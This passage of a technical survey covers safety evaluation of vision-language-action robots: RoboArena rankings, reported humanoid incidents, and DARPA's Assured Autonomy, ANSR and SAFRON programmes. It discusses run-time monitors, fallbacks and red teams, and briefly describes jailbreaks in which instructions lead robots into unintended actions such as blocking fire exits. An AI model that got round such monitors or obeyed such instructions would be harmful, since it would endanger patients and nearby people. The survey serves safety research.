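$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\theta_A - \theta_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function as in SAFE's risk score. An advantage of 1 in ability corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. But some tasks are so easy or so hard that they reveal nothing about which VLA is better, and some favour one VLA in particular. Atreya and colleagues therefore sort the comparisons into hidden groups $t$ with difficulties $\tau_t$:

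$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sum_t \nu_t\, \sigma(\theta_A + \psi_{A,t} - \tau_t)\,\big[1 - \sigma(\theta_B + \psi_{B,t} - \tau_t)\big].$$

$\nu_t$ is the share of comparisons in group $t$, and $\psi_{A,t}$ is any special advantage $A$ has there. Each term is the chance that $A$ solves the task and $B$ doesn't. The program estimates all these quantities from the evaluators' preferences.

RoboArena's ranking matched the reference ranking better than a conventional evaluation with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per VLA did, and 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. The test somewhat favoured RoboArena, because the reference ranking came from the same tasks and included the same rollouts. The result is still good evidence that a small set of fixed tasks can rank general-purpose VLAs incorrectly.

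The VLAs handled changes of viewpoint, lighting and background well. They were most reliable at picking up, placing and pushing objects, and often failed or froze when a task involved cloth, tools, precise alignment or several steps. A language model's summary of the evaluations of π0-FAST-DROID, the strongest VLA, lists "deliberate inaction" among its weaknesses. This may be the most interesting weakness to a safety engineer, because a robot often has to leave something alone.

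### Why a ranking is not a safety rate

The Bradley-Terry model predicts comparisons from the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score $\theta$ changes none of its predictions. The best VLA can therefore have the same lead whether all seven usually succeed or all seven usually fail. NVIDIA reports that the rankings in RoboLab, its simulation benchmark, correlate strongly with RoboArena's. In one set of RoboLab results, π0-FAST succeeded 98 times out of 420 (23.3%) and π0 succeeded 27 times. π0-FAST was clearly better, but both failed too often to be much use on a hospital ward.

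RoboArena's progress scores are closer to a success rate, but like the labels that train SAFE, they measure how much of the task the robot completed, not whether it acted safely.

Evaluators' preferences may even reward risky behaviour. In 11% of comparisons they did not match the progress scores, often because the two VLAs had tied. In those cases, evaluators sometimes chose the one that moved faster or more decisively. This makes sense for an arm alone on a table, but near a patient the slower robot might be safer, and decisive movement can be a sign of false confidence.

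VLAs are also screened before they enter the pool. A trained evaluator tries each new one in several scenes, ready to intervene if it is about to damage the robot. Evaluators then pick tasks that interest them, which need not resemble the work of any hospital or home. Atreya and colleagues add that this freedom makes it hard to vary one condition at a time, and that they have not tested whether dishonest evaluators could distort the ranking.

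RoboArena's evaluators could use the same network to test safety, recording every collision, dropped object and intervention and reporting them per hour of robot time. The numbers would be small at first, and the $3/n$ rule would apply to them too.

### Incidents from 2025 and 2026

Robots in daily use meet conditions that testers did not think of, so field records could show some of what tests miss. But several incidents reported in the press are hard to use as evidence about foundation models, because it is unclear what was controlling the robot.

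Bug's *Policija u Macau privela* describes a case in Macau on 5 March 2026. A woman of about 70 was looking at her phone on the pavement when she noticed a humanoid robot right behind her. She was so frightened that she asked to go to hospital, and she went home early the next morning. The police found that the robot had not touched her. A man was steering it to test it for promotional work, and he received an official warning. The case is relevant to how people react to humanoids, but because a man was steering the robot, it is not evidence of a model's failure.

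Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* (2026) describes two more cases. During a demonstration in China, reported on 17 September, a humanoid kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand. He dodged a second kick and was unhurt. If he also relied on the remote to stop the robot, the same fault caused the danger and removed the safeguard. In an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer pushed a humanoid, which then moved towards him and made kicking motions until staff stepped in. It is unclear from the video whether the movements came from a fixed program, sensors that react to contact or a remote operator.

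The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit that Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American company Figure AI, filed against it in a California federal court on 21 November 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025). He claims the company fired him for warning about the safety of its humanoid robots. According to Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots*, he alleges that a malfunctioning robot narrowly missed an employee when it punched a refrigerator, leaving a gash about six millimetres deep in the steel door. He also alleges that in an impact test a robot produced more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull.

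Figure AI says that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are false. Even if the punch happened as he describes, "malfunctioned" could mean a wrong output from the model, a broken sensor or a software fault.

Incident databases can add to the confusion, since counting every entry as an injury would give the wrong total. OECD's *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025) classifies the lawsuit as an "incident", although according to the entry's explanation, which is labeled as AI-generated, no harm has yet occurred.

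Conventional industrial robots have a much worse accident record, and it is better documented. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* describes the death of a 63-year-old worker in March 2018. The worker had adjusted a sensor, watched the robots run through two cycles and stepped into one robot's area during the third. The Machine Record's *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm* relies on a record from the US workplace safety agency. It reports that in February 2019 an arm ruptured the intestines of a worker who had entered a machine to troubleshoot a laser. Neither account mentions a foundation model. These accidents are a reason to keep people away from moving arms, but counting them as VLA incidents would hide how little is known about VLAs.

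### Why these incidents give no rate

An incident rate needs a reliable count of incidents and the number of hours the robots worked. If a fleet works $T$ hours without a reported injury, and a share $r$ of injuries gets reported, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about

$$\frac{3}{rT} \text{ injuries per hour.}$$

A hundred robots that each work 2,000 hours a year would accumulate 200,000 hours. If all injuries are reported, a year with no reported injuries would put the upper limit on the injury rate at about one per 67,000 hours. If only one injury in ten is reported, that limit rises to about one per 6,700 hours.

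The accounts from Macau, China, Saratov and California give neither $T$ nor $r$. The closest they come to an exposure figure is the Macau robot owner's remark that similar promotions had been going on for about half a year. That would be about 50 hours at two hours a week, or about 1,450 at eight hours a day, so the estimated rate of frightened passers-by could differ by a factor of almost 30.

None of the four accounts mentions a duty to report incidents. Videos helped make three of them known, and a kick in a warehouse without cameras might never become public. Gruendel alleges that Figure AI had no incident-reporting system and did not track near misses. If that is true, even the company could not have calculated its incident rate. The accounts include one hospital visit, no confirmed physical injury and no recall, but they are not a complete list and don't show that such robots are safe.

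Better records may depend on common standards, but Sárosi (2025) found in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* that these lag behind the technology. The review covers 121 studies from 2021 to 2025, most of them about physical safety, with less on cybersecurity and standards. Companies are moving humanoids closer to people. In September 2026, Agility Robotics presented a humanoid designed to work safely beside people, which Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) calls a milestone for the industry. The design may well be safer, but measuring the robot's injury rate will require hours of work with full incident reporting.

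A hospital could start keeping useful records on the first day. For each incident, it would need to record the model version, the instruction, the scene map, the model's output and whether a person was steering the robot. These records would help an investigator tell a hallucinated storeroom from an outdated map, or a jailbreak from a broken sensor. The hospital should also log uneventful hours so that it can calculate an incident rate. It should record near misses in the same detail because they probably happen more often than injuries. If there were ten near misses for every injury, a change in their rate would show up in roughly a tenth of the time. However, a new model could alter that ratio, so fewer near misses after an update would not prove that injuries had become rarer.

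## Assured Autonomy and ANSR, DARPA's measured demonstrations

An incident log can reveal an unsafe model only after the robot is deployed. DARPA launched Assured Autonomy in August 2017 to gather evidence of safety before a vehicle enters service and to keep checking that evidence afterwards. The programme covered vehicles with learning-enabled components, parts whose behaviour comes from training data, such as a network that finds the middle of a runway in a camera image. DARPA later started Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), partly because Assured Autonomy had left a problem unsolved.

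### Evidence with conditions attached

In *Assured Autonomy* (2017), a briefing for bidders, programme manager Sandeep Neema compared two braking systems. In one, a driver presses the pedal and electronics apply the brakes. Engineers already knew how to assure this system. In the other, a trained network detects obstacles and the car brakes by itself. No accepted method could assure this second system.

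The programme's answer was continual assurance. *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a summary from DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, defines this as a process in which engineers give a provisional assurance at the design stage, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it as the vehicle and its surroundings change. Much of the design-stage evidence is conditional. For example, a proof that an aircraft stays near the centre line might hold only while the camera images resemble the training images. A monitor checks this condition as the aircraft moves. If it fails, the proof no longer applies and a simpler backup takes over.

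If $K$ is the condition, the risk of harm has an upper limit:

$$P(\text{harm}) \le P(\text{harm while } K \text{ holds}) + P(K \text{ fails unnoticed}) + P(\text{harm during fallback}).$$

The proof bounds the risk only while $K$ holds. Engineers have to test the monitor to learn how often $K$ fails unnoticed, and test the backup to learn how safe it is.

Neema's briefing set four aims and gave figures for each phase.

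| Aim | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions a design-time check can handle | 10 or more, without learned components | 20, with 1–2 learned components | 40, with 2–4 | 100, with 4–6 |
| Overhead of run-time monitors | no figure | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the assurance case | no figure | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | a tenth as many | a hundredth | a thousandth |

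In the briefing, DARPA labels these figures as illustrations and asks bidders to propose their own measures, so the figures were not pass marks. *DARPA seeks to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2017), a trade-press account of the solicitation, lists the same four aims without numbers.

A dimension is one quantity needed to describe the vehicle and its surroundings, such as speed or heading. The number of combinations of values grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a tool that handles 100 dimensions can't try the combinations one at a time.

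The last row of the table would leave 10 to 100 physical trials, so proofs, simulation and monitors would have to supply nearly all the support for a claim about rare failures. The 10% limit on overhead would probably allow VLSA's movement filter as a monitor, since it takes under 2% of the control cycle, but rule out a guardrail that calls a large language model before every action.

### The first-phase tests

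After 18 months of research, the teams tried their tools on three vehicles. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the results.

| Vehicle | Task | What the software detected | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's small test aircraft | Follow the centre line and avoid obstacles while taxiing | An obstacle | Steered around it |
| Boeing's small test aircraft | The same | A noisy or obscured camera image | Stopped until it could safely continue |
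| Polaris MRZR, a military off-road vehicle | Follow a planned path | Which laser measurements came from the ground and which from obstacles | Drove around the obstacles |
| Undersea vehicle | Inspect structures on the seabed without a map | Changes in operating conditions | Planned a different course of action |

For the aircraft, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, supplied VerifAI, a toolkit that uses formal models and specifications to analyse systems with learned parts. They also developed an "eyes-closed" method, which detects an abnormal input and chooses a safe response.

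Collins Aerospace and its partners tested a different safeguard on Boeing's taxiing system. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, they simulated a defect in the learned component, and their run-time monitors intervened to keep the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes several kinds of monitor. Some check whether the network's outputs exceed set limits or contradict each other. Others don't use the network's outputs and instead track the aircraft itself, for example its position on the runway. A position monitor can catch an error that nobody anticipated, because it detects drift regardless of the cause.

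*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing*, a 2020 conference paper, explains that such monitors are needed because current methods can't verify or certify aircraft systems that contain learned components. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can make the monitors and the backup easier to verify than the component they guard. They probably can on a runway, since a surveyed map and a position sensor are enough to tell whether the aircraft has left it.

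HRL Laboratories first searched for situations in which the MRZR's learned components would behave unexpectedly. The team confirmed in simulation that these situations led to unsafe behaviour before installing the tools on the vehicle. HRL had computer-checked proofs about mathematical models of the components. The proofs do not apply to a component that departs from its model, so a monitor measured how far the vehicle's behaviour had departed from the model.

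Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on the undersea vehicle. The vehicle needed only basic guidance, not detailed instructions, and combined what would normally be several missions into one. DARPA reports that this significantly reduced time and energy, which is evidence about efficiency more than safety.

DARPA's account doesn't include the number of runs or the rates of missed hazards and false alarms. The tests show that a monitor can detect a problem and trigger a suitable response on a real vehicle, but they can't be used to estimate how often it would fail to do so. The organisations that supplied the vehicles also led the evaluations and were expected to explain the challenge problems to the tool developers. That helps engineers get new tools working, but it is a weak test of how the tools handle hazards the engineers haven't thought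 of. Neema said that important work remained before real-world deployment, including better coverage of hazards and more robustness to changes in the environment.

### Later results and what passed into use

We found no public account of the second- and third-phase demonstrations, but Karsai's slides in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* report later work by the Vanderbilt team.

One result is a robustness check on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, the same size as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition. The check took 574 seconds on a single processor core. It covered images of the form

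$$x + a \times \text{noise}, \qquad a \le 2 \times 10^{-8},$$

where $x$ is the original picture and the noise comes from a known method of attack. This is a remarkable size of network to verify, but the changes are far too small to represent a different camera angle or a wet runway.

For changes of that kind, the team used monitors based on conformal prediction. Each monitor scores how unusual a new image is and computes $p$, the share of calibration images that are at least as unusual. If it raised an alarm whenever $p$ fell below 1%, a vehicle that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm about every ten seconds in ordinary conditions.

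The team therefore accumulates evidence over many images. In the simplest version, each image multiplies a running total by

$$\epsilon\, p^{\epsilon-1},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, an image with $p = 0.25$ leaves the total unchanged, and one with $p = 0.01$ multiplies it by 5. Three such images in a row take the total from 1 to 125. If conditions haven't changed and the $p$ values are independent, the chance that the total ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. Successive images from a moving vehicle look alike, so the $p$ values would not be independent. One version of the monitor gets around this by having a generative network produce several random variations of each image.

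In one example, rain of up to 20 on a scale of 100 counts as familiar and heavier rain as a distribution shift. But the monitor detects only that conditions are unfamiliar, and Karsai notes that a rare but ordinary case can also trigger an alarm.

Another safeguard checks the effect of each steering command. The team demonstrated it on a small racing car whose network turns camera images directly into steering, much as a VLA turns them into arm movements. A program computes a set $R$ that contains every state the car could reach over a short period if it kept to the command. With $U$ as the set of unsafe states, such as those in which the car hits an obstacle, the command passes if

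$$R \cap U = \varnothing.$$

Otherwise a backup controller takes over. The check treats the network as a black box, so it would work equally well with a much larger one. But it needs the position of every obstacle and accurate equations for the car's motion. To cover every state the car could reach, $R$ also includes some that it could not, so the check sometimes rejects a safe command.

The programme's most visible product is its software. *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* reports that researchers can get the toolbox through an online platform and that DARPA planned a further release within the Defense Department. It also lists a competition for neural-network verifiers among the programme's results. HRL's contract alone was worth up to $12.6 million over six years and four months, according to the procurement database HigherGov.

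The ideas also reached people who certify software. At a meeting of the Software Certification Consortium (2023), speakers used autonomous taxiing to illustrate an assurance case that engineers keep updating while the aircraft is in service. Boeing (2025) describes a more recent test at a NASA site in California, where a single-engine Cessna taxied under digital commands from a trailer while its pilots largely kept their hands off the controls. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing is working with the European aviation regulator to establish requirements for safety-related AI. It is unclear whether Boeing's current system, or any military vehicle in service, uses anything from Assured Autonomy.

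### When the fallback defeats the mission

By 2022, DARPA had concluded that monitors and backups were not enough. Its solicitation for the new programme, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), credits Assured Autonomy with tools that find defects and avoid the worst consequences. But engineers could repair a faulty network only by retraining it, which doesn't guarantee that the fault will disappear. A network that handles new situations poorly also triggers the backup often, which keeps the vehicle safe but prevents it from completing its mission.

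Collins Aerospace had faced the same conflict with its taxiing system, whose requirements included keeping the aircraft on the runway and minimising unnecessary stops. A monitor that stopped the aircraft at every doubtful image would keep it on the runway but fail to minimise unnecessary stops.

If a vehicle works for an average time $m$ between fallbacks and each fallback lasts an average time $r$, it spends

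$$\frac{m}{m+r}$$

of its time on the mission. An aircraft that taxis for two minutes and then waits for one is moving two-thirds of the time. The cost is higher when a fallback ends the mission. If fallbacks occur at random, a mission of length $T$ finishes without one with probability

$$e^{-T/m}.$$

Suppose an undersea vehicle surfaces whenever its monitor raises an alarm, which happens on average once every three hours. It would complete about 14% of its six-hour inspections. To complete 90%, it would need to average 57 hours between alarms.

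Engineers could make the monitor less sensitive, but it would then miss more hazards. RoboSafe errs in the other direction, raising many false alarms. A better network would ease this tradeoff because the same monitor would need to intervene less often.

### ANSR's hybrid systems

ANSR tries to build better components by joining neural networks to symbolic reasoning, which means reasoning with explicit rules, equations or maps. DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

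- It is robust to changes that a specialist would expect and to changes that an attacker would make.
- An assurance framework supports it by producing and analysing different kinds of evidence about safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to a specification and models of "fitness".

DARPA hypothesises that neural networks generalise badly partly because they lack background knowledge. For example, a network might place a car three metres above the road, and a rule that cars stand on the ground would expose the error. In one possible design, training alternates between adjusting the network and searching for rules or equations that reproduce the data. Once trained, the system revises its answer until the answer fits both the network and the rules.

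The solicitation cites two early results supporting this approach. In one, a system learned its behaviour as a small program that people could read and verify, and the system avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. In the other, symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of where objects were, and in several cases accuracy rose 30–40% above the baseline. But DARPA doesn't expect rules to be enough on their own. It points to Cyc, a database with tens of millions of hand-written rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

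ANSR also asks its assurance teams to divide the situations a system could face into an "assured region", where evidence shows it meets its specification, and regions of no assurance, where they must estimate the risk. This suits an open environment better than a single claim about the whole system. For example, a hospital could accept an assured region that covers chairs and trolleys on a mapped ward, and call a person when the robot meets an oxygen cylinder, though the robot would still need to recognise that it had left the region.

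The test mission is surveillance of a crowded city. A soldier marks an area, and a drone has to search it alone and build a picture of who and what is there. The drone would also carry a payload for "effects", a military term that can include weapons, with a person supervising their use.

Phase 1 splits the mission into parts and tests them in games and simulations. The software that steers the drone receives perfect information about the drone's surroundings, and the software that interprets the scene gets a flight path that people have checked for safety. Phase 2 joins the parts, and phase 3 moves to live exercises at military sites. Testing the parts separately makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, but it misses failures that arise from how the parts interact. For example, a cautious flight path might give the camera a poor view, causing the drone to misidentify a car.

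### A separate evaluator and a 5% target

Unlike Assured Autonomy, ANSR has an evaluator that builds neither the algorithms nor the vehicle. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the evaluator. The solicitation requires the evaluator to act as a red team, attacking the system to test whether the claims about it are true. The evaluator changes mission-relevant details of a scene, such as which types of vehicle are present or how they move, and tries to fool the learned components.

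The target is a performance loss below 5%. If $S_0$ is performance in the original scenes and $S_1$ is performance in the altered ones, a natural measure is

$$\text{loss} = \frac{S_0 - S_1}{S_0}.$$

The solicitation doesn't specify whether 5% means this ratio or five percentage points. Either way, the goal is meaningful only alongside a goal for $S_0$, because a drone that finds only 20% of its targets in both sets of scenes would meet the 5% goal. DARPA therefore also asks for an "order of magnitude" improvement over existing systems. Since it put the accuracy of object recognition at about 60%, this could mean a tenth of the errors, or 96% accuracy, but not ten times the accuracy.

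A drone that succeeds in 80% of the original scenes would succeed in 76% after a 5% loss. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual significance level would take about 1,700 runs in each condition. That many runs are feasible in simulation but almost certainly not in a live exercise.

The simulator is called HAMERITT. In *Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy*, Keno, Pioch and colleagues (2024) describe more than 9,000 variations of its search missions, produced for an interim evaluation in phase 1. The variations differ in the drone's position and route, the weather, the foliage and the camera noise. The drone receives some information as symbols, such as the fact that the red car has a garage on its right, to help it distinguish that car from an identical one nearby. Keep-out zones can apply only at certain times, and any flight path that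 enters an active zone breaks the rules.

Keno and colleagues do not give the evaluation's results. In *NEUSIS*, Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2024) at Monash University tested their own system on a version of the benchmark. They gave a simulated drone five minutes to find particular cars in an area 500 metres square. Their system has three parts: perception software that uses a language model to write short programs, a world model that tracks the probable position of each object, and a planner that decides where to search. They replaced or removed parts to see how much each contributed.

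| Perception | World model | Planner | Targets found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | no | Standard | 29.6% |
| Standard | no | NEUSIS | 31.7% |
| NEUSIS | no | Standard | 36.2% |
| NEUSIS | yes | Standard | 36.3% |
| NEUSIS | no | NEUSIS | 40.3% |
| NEUSIS | yes | NEUSIS | 61.8% |

The world model made almost no difference with the standard planner but raised success by more than 21 percentage points with the NEUSIS planner. A likely reason is that the NEUSIS planner uses the world model's probabilities to decide where to look next. This supports ANSR's idea that explicit knowledge is most useful when the rest of the system can act on it.

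The full system found about twice as many targets as the baseline, but the share of targets missed fell only from 70.4% to 38.2%, well short of a tenfold reduction. Its final reports had a precision of 59.8%, so roughly two in five reported finds were wrong. The world model removes some impossible detections, such as cars inside walls, but it starts with a correct map of the buildings, trees and roads, so the test gives little indication of how the drone would cope with a wrong map.

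These are early results from one team, and they compare different systems instead of measuring how much one system's performance drops when the scene changes. DARPA's *ANSR* programme page lists no results, and no known public report shows that any team has met the 5% target or achieved the tenfold improvement.

On the schedule DARPA gave bidders, the live phase would end around January 2027. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* shows ANSR's budget falling from $19 million in fiscal year 2025 to $4 million in 2026. It attributes the drop to a budget reorganisation and, probably, to the programme nearing its end. DARPA is still funding the underlying idea through a new exploratory programme on combining learning with reasoning for high assurance, which Grosof (2026) presents in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*.

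### From fixed missions to open-ended instructions

Assured Autonomy's vehicles did jobs that engineers had defined in advance. A monitor can check whether an aircraft is on the runway regardless of why it is taxiing. But if a nurse asks a robot to clear a corridor, checking whether it has done so depends on what the nurse meant by "clear". In slides from a University of Maryland panel, included in ARLIS's *Should You Rely on That AI?* (2021), Neema describes the missing specification as a central difficulty with learned systems, since the training data has to serve as one. A foundation model's training data may include much of the internet and data from many robots other than the one the nurse is using.

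The programme's methods for controlling movement carry over better. A check on reachable states could keep a VLA's arm away from a patient, whatever instruction the robot received. It would not detect that the robot was taking the chair to a storeroom that doesn't exist, because the journey could still be free of collisions.

ANSR comes closer to open-ended work because its drones search for things that people describe. But the descriptions in the Monash tests combined two types of car with eight colours, for 16 possibilities. Cai and colleagues also chose the targets so that each description fitted only one car in the search area. The drone never had to ask which car somebody meant, so the tests could not show whether it would do so when a description was ambiguous.

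The rules are also easier to apply than those on a ward. HAMERITT supplies each keep-out zone as an exact shape on the map, whereas RoboGuard has to work out such zones from general rules in English. Even with exact rules, a hybrid system can go wrong by reasoning correctly from a false observation. *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), which describes a system for choosing drone landing sites, names this as the system's main limitation. When the network mislabels part of an image, the error passes into the symbolic reasoning. The system has no known connection to ANSR, but it also combines networks and rules.

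Testing for jailbreaks requires a different attacker from the red team in ANSR's solicitation. That team alters what the drone sees and tries to fool its learned components, whereas a jailbreak can be in the instruction and leave the scene unchanged. The evaluator could add orders that present a keep-out zone as the site of an emergency, and descriptions that fit two cars.

It could also apply the 5% target to changes in wording. When Jeong and colleagues gave π0.5 the less direct instruction for sorting two cubes and left the scene unchanged, the loss was 88% by ANSR's measure, taken as a ratio.

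## SAFRON and SABER, DARPA's small studies and field red teams

SAFRON is a DARPA effort, much smaller than ANSR, on robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In the solicitation, *Safe and Assured Foundation Robots for Open Environments (SAFRON)*, DARPA asks how, and to what extent, researchers can assure that robots with foundation models will "behave only as directed and intended".

"Directed" and "intended" can conflict. If the corridor robot takes the fire extinguisher off the wall, it has followed the order to clear the corridor, but the nurse did not intend that. In a jailbreak, a visitor directs the robot to do something the hospital does not intend. DARPA defines neither word, but it requires bidders to explain how the behaviour they assure relates to the operator's instructions. The word "only" makes the claim stricter because it also rules out side effects, such as knocking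 over a drip stand on the way to the storeroom.

### What DARPA wanted from SAFRON

The solicitation gives three reasons why earlier methods fall short. Formal verifiers work in narrow cases but do not scale to large models. Training and alignment methods are not very robust. No method accounts for the complex behaviour and situations expected in an open environment.

The first two reasons still hold, as the 2026 verification competition and the RoboJailBench tests show. The third is a little too sweeping, because KnowNo had offered a guarantee for ambiguous instructions in 2023, though only for cases like those in its calibration data.

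DARPA prefers assurances that have clearly stated assumptions, extend to complex instructions, and need little extra supervision while the robot works. These assurances may be probabilistic. KnowNo has clearly stated assumptions, but it requires too much human help.

Proofs that something is impossible are also welcome. The solicitation's example has the form

$$\text{for every robot } R \text{ with property } X, \text{ some instruction } l \text{ with } |l| < Y \text{ makes } R \text{ do } Z,$$

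where $|l|$ is the length of the instruction in tokens. A successful jailbreak establishes this for one robot. A proof would cover every robot with property $X$, including robots that nobody has built yet.

Suppose $X$ means "has no check outside its own model", $Z$ is blocking a fire exit, and $Y$ is 50. A hospital would then know that as long as the robot had no outside check, retraining the model could never remove every dangerous short instruction. But the proof might not show how hard such an instruction is to find. DARPA also wants proposers to show that any negative result applies to current or future robots with state-of-the-art abilities, so a theorem about a toy model would not be enough.

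### Small awards without a common test

SAFRON belongs to a DARPA series called Advanced Research Concepts, which gives individual researchers time to explore an early idea. Each award provides $100,000 to $300,000 for up to 12 months, roughly one person's full-time work for a year. Researchers can spend at most $10,000 of the award on materials, equipment and other direct costs. They cannot charge for travel or publication, or subcontract any of the work.

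SAFRON excludes research on human subjects, which is awkward because its question is about what people intend. A project could not, for example, measure how often nurses answer a robot's questions wrongly.

Each team proposes its own technical objectives, measures of success and schedule of monthly or quarterly deliverables. DARPA requires every team to hold a kick-off meeting, report monthly, present progress at each milestone and give a final briefing, but it doesn't set a common robot, list of tasks, attacker or numerical threshold. A project may be entirely theoretical, though DARPA encourages experiments, which should include features of an open environment, such as unfamiliar tasks or instructions whose meaning depends on context.

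This freedom suits exploratory research, because no single test could fairly evaluate both a theorem and a failure detector. But two projects could meet all their milestones without anybody learning which one makes a robot safer. Final reports to DARPA must also describe work that did not succeed. The solicitation does not require researchers to publish these reports, so the published papers may make the projects look more successful than they were.

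Submissions closed on 13 January 2025. The known agreement numbers contain "25", which normally stands for the US fiscal year that ended in September 2025, so with the 12-month limit, most of these awards should have finished by autumn 2026. But a copy of DARPA's SAFRON page from November 2026 still lists the topic as within its period of performance. DARPA may have extended some of the awards, or the page may be out of date.

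### What the awards have produced

Three awards and four papers can be identified from acknowledgements, though there may be others. The newest paper, *SWAP* (Das, Prajapati and colleagues, October 2026), comes from the same University of Southern California award as SAFECAST. Penn Engineering lists SAFRON as one of the funders of *Beyond alignment*, in which Robey and colleagues call for layered guardrails.

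| Institution | Agreement | Published work |
|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania | HR0011-25-3-0135 | *Beyond alignment*, on safeguards for robots with foundation models |
| University of Southern California | HR0011-25-3-0154 | SAFECAST, a failure detector, and SWAP, which switches between VLAs |
| Carnegie Mellon University | HR0011-25-3-0204 | Rewording of instructions, with a limit on harmful rewording, by Jeong and colleagues |

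SWAP uses a small network called a router to decide which VLA controls the arm, because different VLAs are good at different parts of a task. One may move quickly across a table while another grasps more precisely. Each VLA produces a short run of actions, and the router chooses again after every run.

A frozen vision-language model first condenses the camera image and the instruction into 2,048 numbers. To choose a VLA, the router combines these numbers with a code for each VLA and computes a value $Q(o,z)$, which estimates how well the attempt will turn out if VLA $z$ acts next in situation $o$. Das and colleagues train the router on recordings of each VLA working alone. For the physical robot, they used 10 successful and 10 failed rollouts for each of three VLAs on each of three tasks, 180 in total.

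A successful rollout earns a reward of 10 at its last step, and everything else earns 0. Training brings $Q(o_t,z_t)$ close to

$$r_t + \gamma\, V(o_{t+c}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward, $c$ is the number of actions in the run, $V$ is the estimated value of the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the rollout ends, only $r_t$ remains. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, a success ten runs away would be worth 9.0 and one forty runs away 6.7, so the router favours VLAs that get the job done sooner. To avoid overrating a VLA, the team trains two versions of $Q$ and uses the lower value:

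$$z_t = \arg\max_z \min\big(Q_1(o_t,z),\, Q_2(o_t,z)\big).$$

In one rollout, the robot had to put a marker in a bowl. The router chose π0-FAST to cross the table and π0.5 to grasp the marker. The arm then dropped it, and the values of all three VLAs fell. The router picked π0.5 again for a second grasp, which worked, and π0-FAST carried the marker to the bowl. After such a failure, a VLA working alone generally hovered until time ran out.

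The table gives success rates on a physical Franka arm, with ten attempts per cell. For the last two rows, the team added objects that the router had not seen in training.

| Task | π0 | π0.5 | π0-FAST | Random switching | SWAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker into bowl | 30% | 60% | 80% | 60% | 100% |
| Cube into cup | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 90% |
| Cube from cloth into bowl | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
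| Marker into bowl, added objects | 10% | 40% | 40% | not reported | 90% |
| Cube from plate into bowl, added objects | 10% | 30% | 0% | not reported | 80% |

On the first three tasks, SWAP succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts and π0-FAST, the best single VLA, in 19. The 95% confidence intervals are about 83% to 100% and 44% to 80%, so the improvement on these tasks is probably real. SWAP's successful attempts were also shorter, averaging 193 steps compared with 269.

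Random switching succeeded in 20 of 30 attempts, one more than π0-FAST. Das and colleagues suggest that switching itself helps, because a new VLA takes over when the old one gets stuck, but a one-attempt lead is no evidence of that. A better baseline is picking one VLA at random for the whole attempt, which would have succeeded 49% of the time. Random switching did better, but with 30 attempts the difference could still be due to chance.

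SWAP did worse in simulation. With five VLAs and a set of altered tasks, it succeeded 62.7% of the time. Three of the five VLAs did better alone, and the best reached 80.8%. Das and colleagues attribute much of the gap to π0, which was the best VLA on the original tasks but fourth on the altered ones. The router had learned to favor π0 and kept doing so on the altered tasks. Removing π0 raised SWAP's success rate to 70.7%, but an engineer would need results from the new environment to know which VLA to remove, and could use those results to pick the best VLA instead. In a second test with two VLAs, SWAP reached 89.0% on altered tasks, while π0.5 alone reached 92.0%.

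Random switching among the five VLAs succeeded only 2.7% of the time, because some of them behaved in incompatible ways. An assurance case for such a robot needs more than tests of each VLA alone, since those do not show what happens when one takes over from another halfway through a movement. With three VLAs and 20 choices per task, there are about 3.5 billion possible sequences.

SWAP's reward also does not account for harm, so a VLA that finishes sooner by swinging the arm close to a patient would get a higher value. The router always picks a VLA, even when it gives all of them low values. Stopping the robot when all the values fall below a threshold might turn SWAP into a failure detector, and conformal prediction could set that threshold, but Das and colleagues did not try this. They tested only short tabletop tasks and expect that longer ones would need rewards for intermediate steps.

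Most of this work addresses the "directed" part of DARPA's question. SWAP and instruction steering make a robot more likely to complete its assigned task, and SAFECAST warns when the robot is about to fail. Only instruction steering has the kind of guarantee DARPA prefers, and that guarantee covers the rewording, not the robot's safety.

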